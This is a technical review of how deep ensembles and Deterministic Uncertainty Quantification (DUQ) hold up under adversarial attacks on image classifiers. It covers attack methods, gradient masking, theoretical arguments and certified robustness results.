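# Deep Ensembles and Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) under Adversarial Attack: The Robustness Evidence

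## The methods and the attacks used to test them

A neural-network classifier takes an input, in this literature nearly always an image, and returns a probability for each class in its training data. Users tend to treat the largest probability as the model's confidence, but it is a poor guide to error because networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers and to images of things absent from their training data. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that aims to produce confidence scores that fall when a prediction is unreliable.

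A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that started training from different random weights. DUQ, short for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, is a single network that scores an input by its distance to learned class centres. Their inventors designed them for ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar data. Other researchers then asked whether either method still works when somebody deliberately alters the input to fool it.

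### Adversarial examples, budgets and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Typically, it is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that the network now misclassifies.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each value may rise or fall by at most 8. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the same budget appears as 8/255, or about 0.031. A classifier can resist attacks at one budget and fail badly at double that, so a robustness figure means very little without its budget.

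The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, which measure how the model's loss (its training error on an input) responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A transfer attack needs no such knowledge of its target. The attacker computes the altered image on one model and tries it on another, hoping that the two share weaknesses. An attack computed on one member of an ensemble (one of its networks) and then tried on the whole ensemble is a transfer attack, even if the attacker has full access to that member. A white-box attack on an ensemble has to use the gradients of all the members together.

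The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, a model with weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, it computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses one gradient computation to find whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by the full budget ε in that direction. It relies on the worst direction at the original image still being the worst at distance ε, which is often false for a deep network.

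Projected gradient descent, PGD, drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, normally well below ε, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. The attacker chooses the number of steps, from ten for a light attack to several hundred for a heavy one.

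PGD can get stuck because the loss may have many peaks within the budget, and a single run climbs only one of them. Attackers therefore use random restarts, in which they run PGD again from new random starting points within the budget and keep the best result. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it, so adding restarts can lower a model's measured robustness but never raise it. The drop is sometimes large enough to overturn a published claim.

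Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead the attack to them, so even a hundred restarts may fail for the same reason as the first run. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence under test.

### The deep ensemble recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard recipe for deep ensembles, which includes an optional step that is important to the study of adversarial robustness.

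The training loss should be a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number $S(p,q)$ to a predicted distribution $p$ when outcomes follow a distribution $q$, with higher numbers for better predictions. It is proper if $S(p,q) \le S(q,q)$, with equality only when $p = q$, so a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The usual cross-entropy loss for classification already meets this condition, as does the squared-error loss known as the Brier score.

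The method then trains $M$ networks independently, with $M = 5$ by default. Each network is trained on the whole training set, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each network on its own random resample of the data, and found that it made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training points.

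At prediction time, average the probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x).$$

Uncertainty is measured from this average, either by its entropy (how evenly it spreads over the classes) or by its largest value. Suppose three of five members give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the other two give the reverse. The average is 0.58 for cat and 0.42 for dog, so the ensemble is uncertain. But if all five give 0.9 to the same wrong class, the average is also 0.9. When every member is confident, the ensemble is uncertain only if the members disagree, so ensembling can protect against an attack only if the altered image doesn't fool them all in the same way.

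FGSM training is the optional part of the recipe. For each training image, it builds an FGSM version $x'$ with ε at 1% of the input range, which is 2.55 for pixels from 0 to 255, and then minimises $\ell(\theta_m, x, y) + \ell(\theta_m, x', y)$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this form of adversarial training to make predictions change smoothly around each training point, not as a security measure. Smoothing in all $2^D$ sign directions around a $D$-dimensional input would be ideal but is infeasible for an image, whereas FGSM finds a direction in which the loss is high with little computation. FGSM did better than their control, which trained on a randomly chosen sign direction.

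On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM training improved accuracy and uncertainty scores at every ensemble size. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. The researchers lacked the computing power to test FGSM training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they tested only ensembling, which cut the error rate from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five. They concluded that adversarial training is not always strictly necessary.

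The paper claims no protection against attackers, in the main text or the appendices, and reports no attack on any trained ensemble. A few passages might suggest otherwise out of context. One mentions Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial training improves a classifier's robustness. Another calls deep ensembles "significantly more robust", but it compares them with Monte Carlo dropout, a rival uncertainty method, on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar letters, without any attack. The closing discussion describes adversarial examples as "a particularly hard case of out-of-distribution examples", meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data. It credits two other groups with exploring ensembles against them and suggests this as a topic for research, but reports no result.

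### DUQ step by step

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced DUQ in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). They revived radial basis function networks, a 1990s design that classifies by distance, and made them trainable at modern scale. They objected that an ordinary classifier's output probabilities must sum to one, so the model has to divide them among the known classes even when none fits.

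DUQ first passes the input through a feature extractor $f_\theta$, a standard deep network without its final softmax layer (the layer that turns scores into probabilities). The extractor outputs a vector of $d$ numbers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, van Amersfoort and colleagues used the common ResNet-18 architecture with $d = 512$.

Each class $c$ then has its own learned matrix $W_c$, which maps the features to a vector of length $n$, and a centroid $e_c$ of the same length. The model compares the two with a kernel, a function that converts distance to similarity:

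$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f_\theta(x) - e_c \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel value is 1 when the features land exactly on the centroid and falls towards 0 as they move away, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, which worked best in the DUQ paper's image experiments, the kernel value is about 0.61 at a mean squared distance of 0.01 and less than 0.01 at a mean squared distance of 0.1.

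DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value $K_c$, which is the class with the nearest centroid. It also uses this value to measure uncertainty. A value near 1 means the input is close to a known class, and a low value means it is far from all of them. The kernel values need not sum to one, so they can all be close to zero.

For training, DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the binary cross-entropy losses, with $y_c$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

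$$L(x,y) = -\sum_c \Big( y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \Big).$$

This pulls the features towards the right centroid and pushes them away from the others. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ and the matrices $W_c$. The centroids move by a different rule, an exponential moving average. If a training batch contains $n_c$ examples of class $c$, the update is

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c f_\theta(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c},$$

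where the sum runs over those $n_c$ examples and $\gamma$ usually lies between 0.99 and 0.999. Each centroid is thus a slowly changing average of where its class has been landing. Left alone, the centroids drift ever further apart, and a penalty on the size of the network's weights prevents this.

One problem remains. Nothing so far stops the feature extractor from mapping a strange input to the same place as a familiar one, an effect that van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. If that happens, distance in feature space is worthless as a warning. Their answer is a two-sided gradient penalty, which they add to the loss with a weight $\lambda$:

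$$\lambda \Big( \big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c \big\rVert_2^2 - 1 \Big)^2.$$

The penalty is smallest when the squared length of the gradient is exactly 1. It discourages both outputs that change sharply when the input barely changes and outputs that do not respond to it. A one-sided version applies only to squared lengths above 1. On a two-dimensional toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the one-sided penalty left regions of false confidence far from the data, while the two-sided penalty did not.

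The theory behind the penalty is weak. The DUQ paper calls its own argument speculative, since the penalty has no effect on input directions at right angles to the gradient, and collapse still seems mathematically possible. The evidence for the penalty is empirical. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the penalty (at $\lambda = 0.5$) raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

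The second half of the DUQ paper consists of experiments, none of which uses adversarial inputs. They include a toy problem and two tests of whether a model can detect unfamiliar images. In the first test, a model trained on pictures of clothing has to detect handwritten digits. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.861 for a five-member ensemble. In the second, which uses CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the five-member ensemble did marginally better than DUQ, with an AUROC of 0.933. The appendices give training settings, the entropy formula for ensembles, and some failed alternatives to the gradient penalty. DUQ's practical advantage is its speed at test time, when it ran about four times as fast as the ensemble, although it took almost exactly as long as the ensemble to train per pass through the data.

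The DUQ paper mentions robustness to attack once, in its review of related work. Ross and Doshi-Velez had penalised gradients, pushing them towards zero, to make classifiers harder to attack. van Amersfoort and colleagues note that their aim is different because they sometimes want the gradient to be larger. DUQ therefore deliberately keeps some of the sensitivity to the input that the earlier defence tried to remove. This does not necessarily make DUQ weak, since its penalty also restrains large gradients and applies to the summed kernel values rather than to the classification loss. But a gradient penalty alone is not evidence of robustness. The DUQ paper tests no attacks, although Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote it, were already familiar with them. They had published a paper in 2018 on using uncertainty to detect adversarial examples, which the DUQ paper cites only for a remark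 about a handwritten 3 that resembles an 8.

### SNGP, DUE and DDU

DUQ belongs to a family of distance-aware models, single networks whose uncertainty is meant to grow with distance from the training data. Three later members, SNGP, DUE and DDU, appear in the robustness studies. They use spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch distances by more than a set amount. SNGP and DUE, but not DDU, also use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns to a default level of uncertainty as inputs move away from the data.

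The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) applies spectral normalisation throughout the network and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process built from random features. It outputs a distribution over class scores instead of a single set of scores, and a wide distribution moves the predicted probabilities closer to uniform.

Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) also places a Gaussian process on top of distance-aware features and trains the two together, an approach called deep kernel learning. It approximates the Gaussian process with a small set of learned reference points, while SNGP uses random features.

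Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) trains a softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images. It treats a new input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians, and separately uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure ambiguity between known classes.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

These methods are still current. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. It names the computing they require as their main drawback, since five networks need five times as much as one. It gives ensembles its top rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and gives DUQ, DDU and DUE the same rating as a group. The group rating is a little generous to DUQ, because the only evidence cited for it is the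 2023 paper that introduced DDU.

In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of undergraduate course notes from the University of Groningen, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) presents ensembles, DUQ and DDU side by side and judges DDU considerably easier to implement than DUQ. Neither these notes nor Gillis and Trappenberg include FGSM adversarial training in their description of an ensemble. "Deep ensemble" now means the version without this training, so any benefit the training might have brought in 2016 does not automatically carry over.

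*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with ready-made versions of deep ensembles, DUQ, DDU and SNGP (DUE is still on the list of methods to add). Its DUQ settings, a length scale of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, are the ones from the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiment, and its ensembles have ten members. When the library starts from an already trained network, the members share their starting weights and differ only through the randomness of further training. This is a weaker source of disagreement than the original method calls for, which could matter to anyone attacking such an ensemble.

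These benchmarks cover errors that nobody caused deliberately. Hofman and colleagues compare methods mainly on selective prediction (withholding the least certain answers), detecting unfamiliar images and choosing which data to label next. On ImageNet, the deep ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting very unfamiliar images, though the single network was highly competitive at selective prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg's evaluation standards add image corruptions of increasing severity, such as noise and blur, but no adversarial attacks. An attacker adapts to the model's weak points in a way that these corruptions do not, so a top score on these benchmarks doesn't show whether a method can withstand an attack.

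### Two claims of protection and how to measure them

A claim that a method "protects" against adversarial examples can mean that the model still classifies altered inputs correctly or that it flags them. A model can do either without the other. One that misclassifies every attacked image might still be useful if its uncertainty rose sharply each time, because a person could then step in. Another might classify most attacked images correctly but give no warning about the rest.

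For keeping the right answer, the measure is robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If $x_i'$ is the attacked version of the $i$-th of $N$ test images and $\hat{y}(x_i')$ the model's prediction for it,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}(x_i') = y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number is only ever an upper bound on the truth. An image that survives twenty steps of PGD has survived twenty steps of PGD, and a better attack may still break it. Hence the strength of the attack deserves at least as much attention as the headline percentage.

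Measuring how well a model flags attacked images requires different metrics. One is AUROC, used here as the chance that an attacked image gets a higher uncertainty score than a clean one. Another is the rejection rate, the share of inputs on which the model declines to answer because its confidence is below a threshold. The rejection rate on attacked images has to be reported with the rate on clean images at the same threshold, since a model that rejects everything would score 100%. Perhaps the most useful figure for somebody running a real system is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong but does not reject. Some studies might count every attacked image and others only those that changed the model's answer, which can give quite different results for the same model.

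A fair test of whether a method flags adversarial inputs also needs an attacker who tries both to cause a misclassification and to keep the uncertainty score low. Standard FGSM and PGD are designed only to cause the misclassification, so catching their output doesn't show that a detector can withstand an attacker trying to evade it. With DUQ, a single objective can serve both goals because the class decision and the confidence come from the same kernel values. Raising $K_c$ for a wrong class can make the model both wrong and confident. Raising an ensemble's averaged probability for a wrong class has the same effect. In DDU, the softmax layer picks the class and a separate density measures familiarity, so the altered image has to get past both.

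## What mathematical analysis predicts

Deep ensembles may resist attack because an image that fools one member may leave the others correct, so that the members disagree. DUQ's confidence falls with distance from the training data, so it should flag an altered image that lies far from that data.

An attacked image is very close to the original in Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, while two unrelated photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart. The attacked image can be far from the data only in the sense that its fine detail almost never occurs in natural images.

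### The idealised Bayesian argument

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved a theorem that formalises the hope about distance. This paper is separate from their detection study of the same year. The theorem concerns Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over a probability distribution of weights and so act as infinite ensembles.

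The proof covers two classes. Pick a threshold $\tau$, say 0.1, and call a prediction confident if the probability $p$ of class 1 is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$. Every network in the average must fit the training set perfectly, and no training image may carry both labels. The averaged output is continuous, so each training image has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and keeps the same class. Outside all the balls, the theorem assumes high uncertainty:

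$$\mathcal{H}(p) \;\ge\; \mathcal{I}(\omega; p) \;>\; \mathcal{H}(\tau).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $\mathcal{I}$ is the mutual information between the weights $\omega$ and the label. The mutual information is large when the averaged networks disagree. The first inequality always holds, and the second is the assumption. Together they imply that $p$ lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. Every input is therefore either inside a ball, where it gets the training image's class, or outside every ball, where the model is not confident. Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it, so no input is adversarial.

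The networks must also have built-in invariance to every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image. Without it, the theorem would still hold, but the model would give no answer on most ordinary test images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two concentric spheres, one per class. If the model treats all rotations of a point alike, one training point per sphere is enough to cover both spheres.

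The proof depends almost entirely on its assumption about uncertainty. The balls come from continuity alone and may be tiny, so the proof gives no perturbation budget. It also takes the nearby training image's label as the true label for any image in the ball. Under its definition, an attacker who pushes every image out of its ball, so that the model declines to answer, has not produced an adversarial example. The theorem therefore covers flagging but not robust accuracy. Gal and Smith acknowledge much of this. They write, "Ours is not an 'existence' proof", and add that in some models uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all.

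An appendix extends the argument to an idealised radial basis function network, provided its output becomes uniform fast enough away from the data. DUQ is a radial basis function network, but its kernel measures distance in feature space rather than input space, so feature collapse would violate the theorem's condition.

Gal and Smith tested how close a real model comes to the ideal. They generated images of three digits from a model that gave the true probability density of each image. As an attack proceeded, the density fell, even while the images still looked like the originals. They then attacked a Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate method that is too slow for large networks. With perturbations of up to 0.1, a multi-step attack changed the predicted label on 14% of images, while random noise of the same size changed it on 10%. For an ordinary network, the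 figures were 52% and 3%. With perturbations of up to 0.2, the attack succeeded on 32% of images for the Bayesian network and 97% for the ordinary one.

That is a large difference, but each attack step used the gradient of a single sampled network, which is a noisy estimate of the average gradient across all of them. Averaging over many samples at each step would have given the attacker a better estimate. The result most relevant to deep ensembles is less encouraging. Gal and Smith mapped "holes", regions far from the data where a model is still confident, and found more of them in an ensemble of ordinary networks than in an ensemble of networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units at prediction time.

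### A linear example for ensembles

How much could disagreement between members help against an attacker who knows all of them? The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding.

Let each member's margin be its score for the right class minus its score for the nearest wrong one. Suppose that all members have the same margin at the original image, and that each margin changes linearly nearby, with a gradient of length $G$. Split the squared length into a share $\rho$ that all members have in common and a remainder that is private to each:

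$$g_m = G\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,u + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_m\right),$$

where the unit vectors $u, v_1, \dots, v_M$ are all at right angles to one another. Averaging leaves the common part alone and partly cancels the private parts:

$$\lVert \bar g \rVert = G\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$ and five members, the averaged gradient is 0.63 times as long as a single member's, so the attacker needs 1.58 times the perturbation needed against one member. Each additional member helps less than the last, and at this value of $\rho$ the factor never exceeds 2.

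| Shared part of squared gradient, $\rho$ | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If an ordinary network fails at a budget of 1/255, a factor of 1.58 means the ensemble fails at about 1.6/255, so a test at 8/255 would show no benefit.

The same ensemble, with five members and $\rho = 0.25$, looks stronger against a transfer attack. An attacker who follows one member's gradient lowers the average margin at only 0.4 times the rate at which it lowers that member's margin, and so needs 2.5 times the perturbation. This factor differs from the earlier 1.58 entirely because the attack is different.

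These factors apply to the gradient's Euclidean length. Under a per-pixel budget, the relevant measure is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The factors still hold roughly if the gradients are spread over all pixels with irregular signs. If the part of each member's gradient that the others don't share falls on a separate set of pixels, these parts don't cancel and the ensemble gains no robustness.

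The value of $\rho$ for real networks has to be measured. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect independently trained members to have roughly orthogonal gradients, which corresponds to $\rho \approx 0$. This is in tension with their starting observation that adversarial examples often transfer between models. Adam and Speciel measure diversity by the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence in the right class at once. For one network this share is a half, since half of all directions point against any given gradient. For $M$ orthogonal gradients it is $1/2^M$, or about 3% for five members.

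An attacker can use the members' gradients to choose a direction instead of picking one at random. If the gradients are orthogonal, a step against their average lowers all five confidences together. More generally, some direction lowers every member's confidence unless a positively weighted sum of the gradients is exactly zero, which will practically never happen with five unrelated vectors in 3,072 dimensions. The attacker also doesn't have to fool every member. Adam and Speciel count an attack as successful only if all members give the same wrong answer, but the averaged prediction can change while some members are still right.

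The paper also warns against reading its measure as a robustness score. Three copies of one adversarially trained network would score 0.5, the worst possible value, but might still resist attacks better than three diverse networks with standard training. An ensemble would score 0, the best possible value, if each member predicted the same class for every input and no two members shared a class, but it would be useless as a classifier.

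### What DUQ's gradient penalty limits

DUQ's penalty pulls the squared length of one gradient, that of the summed kernel values, towards 1. It would be natural to assume that this stops small pixel changes from having large effects. Again as an illustration, suppose that training succeeds completely and the gradient at some image has length exactly 1. To first order, an attacker with a per-pixel budget ε can change the sum by

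$$\epsilon \lVert \nabla \rVert_1 \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{D}\,\lVert \nabla \rVert_2 = \frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\times 1 \approx 1.74.$$

A kernel value lies between 0 and 1, so a permitted change of 1.74 exceeds its whole range. The change reaches this maximum when the gradient is equally large on every pixel. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, the change is about 1.39, which still exceeds the range. The attacker is limited to a small change only if the gradient is concentrated on very few pixels. If it is confined to a single pixel, the change is 0.03. These figures are for pixel values from 0 to 1. If the software first divides those values by a standard deviation of, say, 0.25, the same budget is four times as large in the network's units, and the limit rises to about 7.

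The penalty also applies to the sum of the kernel values, which is the wrong quantity for adversarial robustness. Suppose an attack lowers the kernel value for "cat" from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises "dog" from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has gone from confidently right to confidently wrong, yet the sum is 1.0 before and after. Even very steep gradients of the two kernels cancel in the sum if they point in opposite directions. The penalty might register the change if the features had to cross an empty region between the two centroids, because both kernel values would be low there. But during training the penalty is applied at the training images, not along the path between classes.

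A penalty is in any case only a pressure on training. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, point out that a network trained this way may not have the desired property at the end, and that no theoretical bound on its sensitivity follows. The property they have in mind, called bi-Lipschitzness, is a pair of limits on how a function $f$ may stretch or shrink distances:

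$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that distance-aware models need the lower limit to prevent feature collapse and the upper limit for smoothness. Only the upper limit hinders an attacker. The lower limit requires the network to respond to small changes, which gives the attack a gradient to follow, though the response does not necessarily lead towards a wrong class.

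If the distance between features and any centroid can change by at most $L$ per unit of pixel distance, an image at distance $d_r$ from the right centroid and $d_w$ from the nearest wrong one keeps its class under any perturbation shorter than $(d_w - d_r)/(2L)$. With $L = 1$ and a gap of 1 between the two distances, that length is 0.5, while an attacker at the usual budget of 8/255 can use perturbations as long as 1.74. Even a DUQ model with a true upper limit on this rate of change would therefore need widely spaced centroids to guarantee robustness at that budget.

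SNGP, DUE and DDU instead use spectral normalisation to limit each layer, and these limits multiply across layers. If each of eight residual blocks adds to its input a correction that can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.9, then each block stretches distances by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9, and the whole stack by a factor between $10^{-8}$ and about 170. The true sensitivity may be much lower than 170, but the guarantee is too loose to rule out an attack. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi showed this looseness in a small example, where a spectrally normalised network could fit the line $y = 50x$ only once they set the nominal limit to about 100.

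### How the kernel can mask gradients

A weak guarantee does not mean that an attack will succeed in practice, and DUQ has a feature that could make standard attacks fail for the wrong reason. Write $d$ for the root-mean-square distance between an image's features and a centroid. With the usual length scale of 0.1, the kernel and its slope are

$$K = e^{-50d^2}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dd} = -100\,d\,e^{-50d^2}.$$

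The slope is about −6 at $d = 0.1$ and about $-2\times10^{-20}$ at $d = 1$, where the kernel value has fallen to about $2\times10^{-22}$. These numbers are also only illustrative. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 test images have a largest kernel value very close to 1, but they do not report the distances to the wrong centroids, which an attacker has to reduce.

A tiny gradient alone does not stop FGSM or the sign-based form of PGD, because both use only the sign of each gradient entry, which is as informative at $10^{-20}$ as at 1. An attack whose steps are proportional to the raw gradient would barely change the input.

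Numerical precision limits sign-based attacks. The smallest positive single-precision number is about $10^{-45}$, so the kernel value rounds to exactly zero once $d$ exceeds about 1.44. In half precision, which many people use to save memory, this happens at about 0.59. The gradient and its sign are then also zero, so the attack stops changing the input. A random restart helps only if it lands much closer to the wrong centroid.

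An untargeted attack, which tries to increase the model's training loss, can run into trouble well before that. For the right class, DUQ's loss is $-\log K = 50d^2$, which has a usable gradient that pushes the image away from the right centroid. For each wrong class, the loss is $-\log(1-K)$, which is almost equal to $K$ and so almost flat when $K$ is tiny. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so a term of size $10^{-20}$ disappears when the software adds it to one of ordinary size. The attack therefore gets almost no gradient toward any wrong centroid. It will tend to produce images that are far from every centroid and have low kernel values for every class, which an evaluator could easily mistake for successful detection.

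An attacker can avoid saturated gradients by choosing a wrong class and minimising $50d^2$ for that class, which has a slope of 100 at $d = 1$. The goal stays the same, since the nearest centroid always has the largest kernel value. The software must calculate this from the distance, because taking a logarithm cannot recover the distance once the kernel value has rounded to zero. Saturating gradients were one reason researchers abandoned radial basis function networks in the 1990s, and van Amersfoort and colleagues chose their loss partly to fix the problem during training. The fix works for whichever class is given as the label, so it also helps an attacker who supplies a wrong one. A test of DUQ that reports only FGSM or untargeted PGD cannot show whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the gradients were numerically too small. Repeat tests have shown that ensembles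 can also mask gradients.

### What certificates prove for ensembles

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes a model's prediction for a given image. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack within that set, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, considered three ways to combine members' predictions. Under unanimity, the ensemble answers only if all members agree, and otherwise rejects the image. Under majority, more than half must agree. Under averaging, the ensemble adds up the members' class scores and picks the highest. They proved that a certificate for averaging also covers unanimity. If the right class has a higher average score than every wrong class at every permitted perturbation, then at each perturbation, for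 each wrong class, at least one member must score the right class higher. The members therefore can't all agree on a wrong answer, although the ensemble may reject the image.

Jonas and Evans ran their experiments on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.1. A single network trained to be certifiably robust on all digits was certified robust on 72.7% of test images. Averaging ensembles of two, five and ten networks reached 78.1%, 85.3% and 85.6%. These guarantees are real, but the members are very unlike those of a deep ensemble, because Jonas and Evans trained each one to be certifiably robust for particular digits. In the ten-member ensemble every network specialised in a single digit, and the one for the digit 3 was certified robust on only 8.5% of all images alone. Not every kind of diversity helped, since a pair of networks trained to resist being pushed *towards* even or odd digits reached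 only 35.6%. The verified averaging also works on raw scores, which a linear layer can combine, whereas a deep ensemble averages probabilities. Jonas and Evans say that their methods cannot yet scale beyond tiny models.

Majority voting can also be certified. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that weighted voting is sound if the certified votes for one class outweigh all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival, because only uncertified members can change their vote within the budget. With five equal members, three must hold certificates for the same class. The vote can have correct certificates on more or fewer images than its members do, depending on how much the members' correctly certified images overlap. If three members each have correct certificates on half of the images, the vote can have them on anywhere from 25% to 75%. Jonas and Evans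 could certify almost no images for their five-member ensembles by counting members this way.

Checking an ensemble exactly is even harder. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who choose at random from a set of perturbations. They proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether any such attack can inflict a given expected loss on every member, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Their prototype did verify several image-classification ensembles.

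The cancellation in the linear example does appear in one kind of certificate. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, bounded each member's margin from below by a linear function of the perturbation, then averaged these functions with chosen weights. The guaranteed margin of the ensemble is

$$-\epsilon\,\Big\lVert \sum_t \alpha_t L_t \Big\rVert_1 + \sum_t \alpha_t c_t,$$

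where $L_t$ is member $t$'s sensitivity to each pixel, $c_t$ is its margin before the sensitivity is subtracted, and $\alpha_t$ is its weight. If the noisy parts of the $L_t$ cancel, the subtracted term shrinks. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with twelve members that already had certified training, choosing the weights well reduced the share of images without a certificate from 36% under plain averaging to 34%. That is a modest gain.

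*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras et al., 2023) gives the most general analysis, and its results are mostly unfavorable to ensembles. Its robustness certificate depends on the prediction gap $r$, the difference between a model's two highest class probabilities. If no class probability can change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, no perturbation of size up to $r/(2L)$ can change the prediction. When all members have the same $L$ and agree on the two leading classes, the ensemble's gap is the average of theirs, so its certificate can't be better than its best member's.

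Improvement requires members that agree on the first choice and differ on the second. Say one member gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and another gives "cat" 0.6 and "fox" 0.4. Each has a gap of 0.2, while the average has cat at 0.6, the others at 0.2, and a gap of 0.4. Petrov and colleagues proved a ceiling on this effect for $K$ classes, where $\bar r$ is the best member's gap:

$$r_{\text{ens}} \le \bar r + \frac{1-\bar r}{2} - \frac{1-\bar r}{2(K-1)}.$$

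With ten classes, ensembling could raise a best gap of 0.2 to at most 0.56, but a best gap of 0.9 to at most 0.94, so it can add little when the members are already robust.

Averaging members' predictions can also make an ensemble less robust. If one member gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 and another gives the reverse, each has a gap of 0.8 between the classes, but their average is an exact tie, so the smallest perturbation can change the prediction. Petrov and colleagues proved that whenever two members disagree on the top class, some weighting of the members produces such a tie. If all members agree on the top class, the ensemble is at least as robust as its least robust member, but it can't correct any member's mistakes.

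They checked this on four published ensembles, three for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The members used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image and gives a known $L$. No CIFAR-10 ensemble had a larger certificate than its best member on any of 1,000 images, and the ImageNet ensemble did on only seven of 500. The ensembles did worse than all their members on 3.3% to 4.1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10.2% of the ImageNet images. Each ensemble had a larger certificate than one fixed member on fewer than half of the images. The guarantees are also small. By the formula above, the average CIFAR-10 gaps correspond to Euclidean distances of roughly 0.11 to 0.29, far below 1.74.

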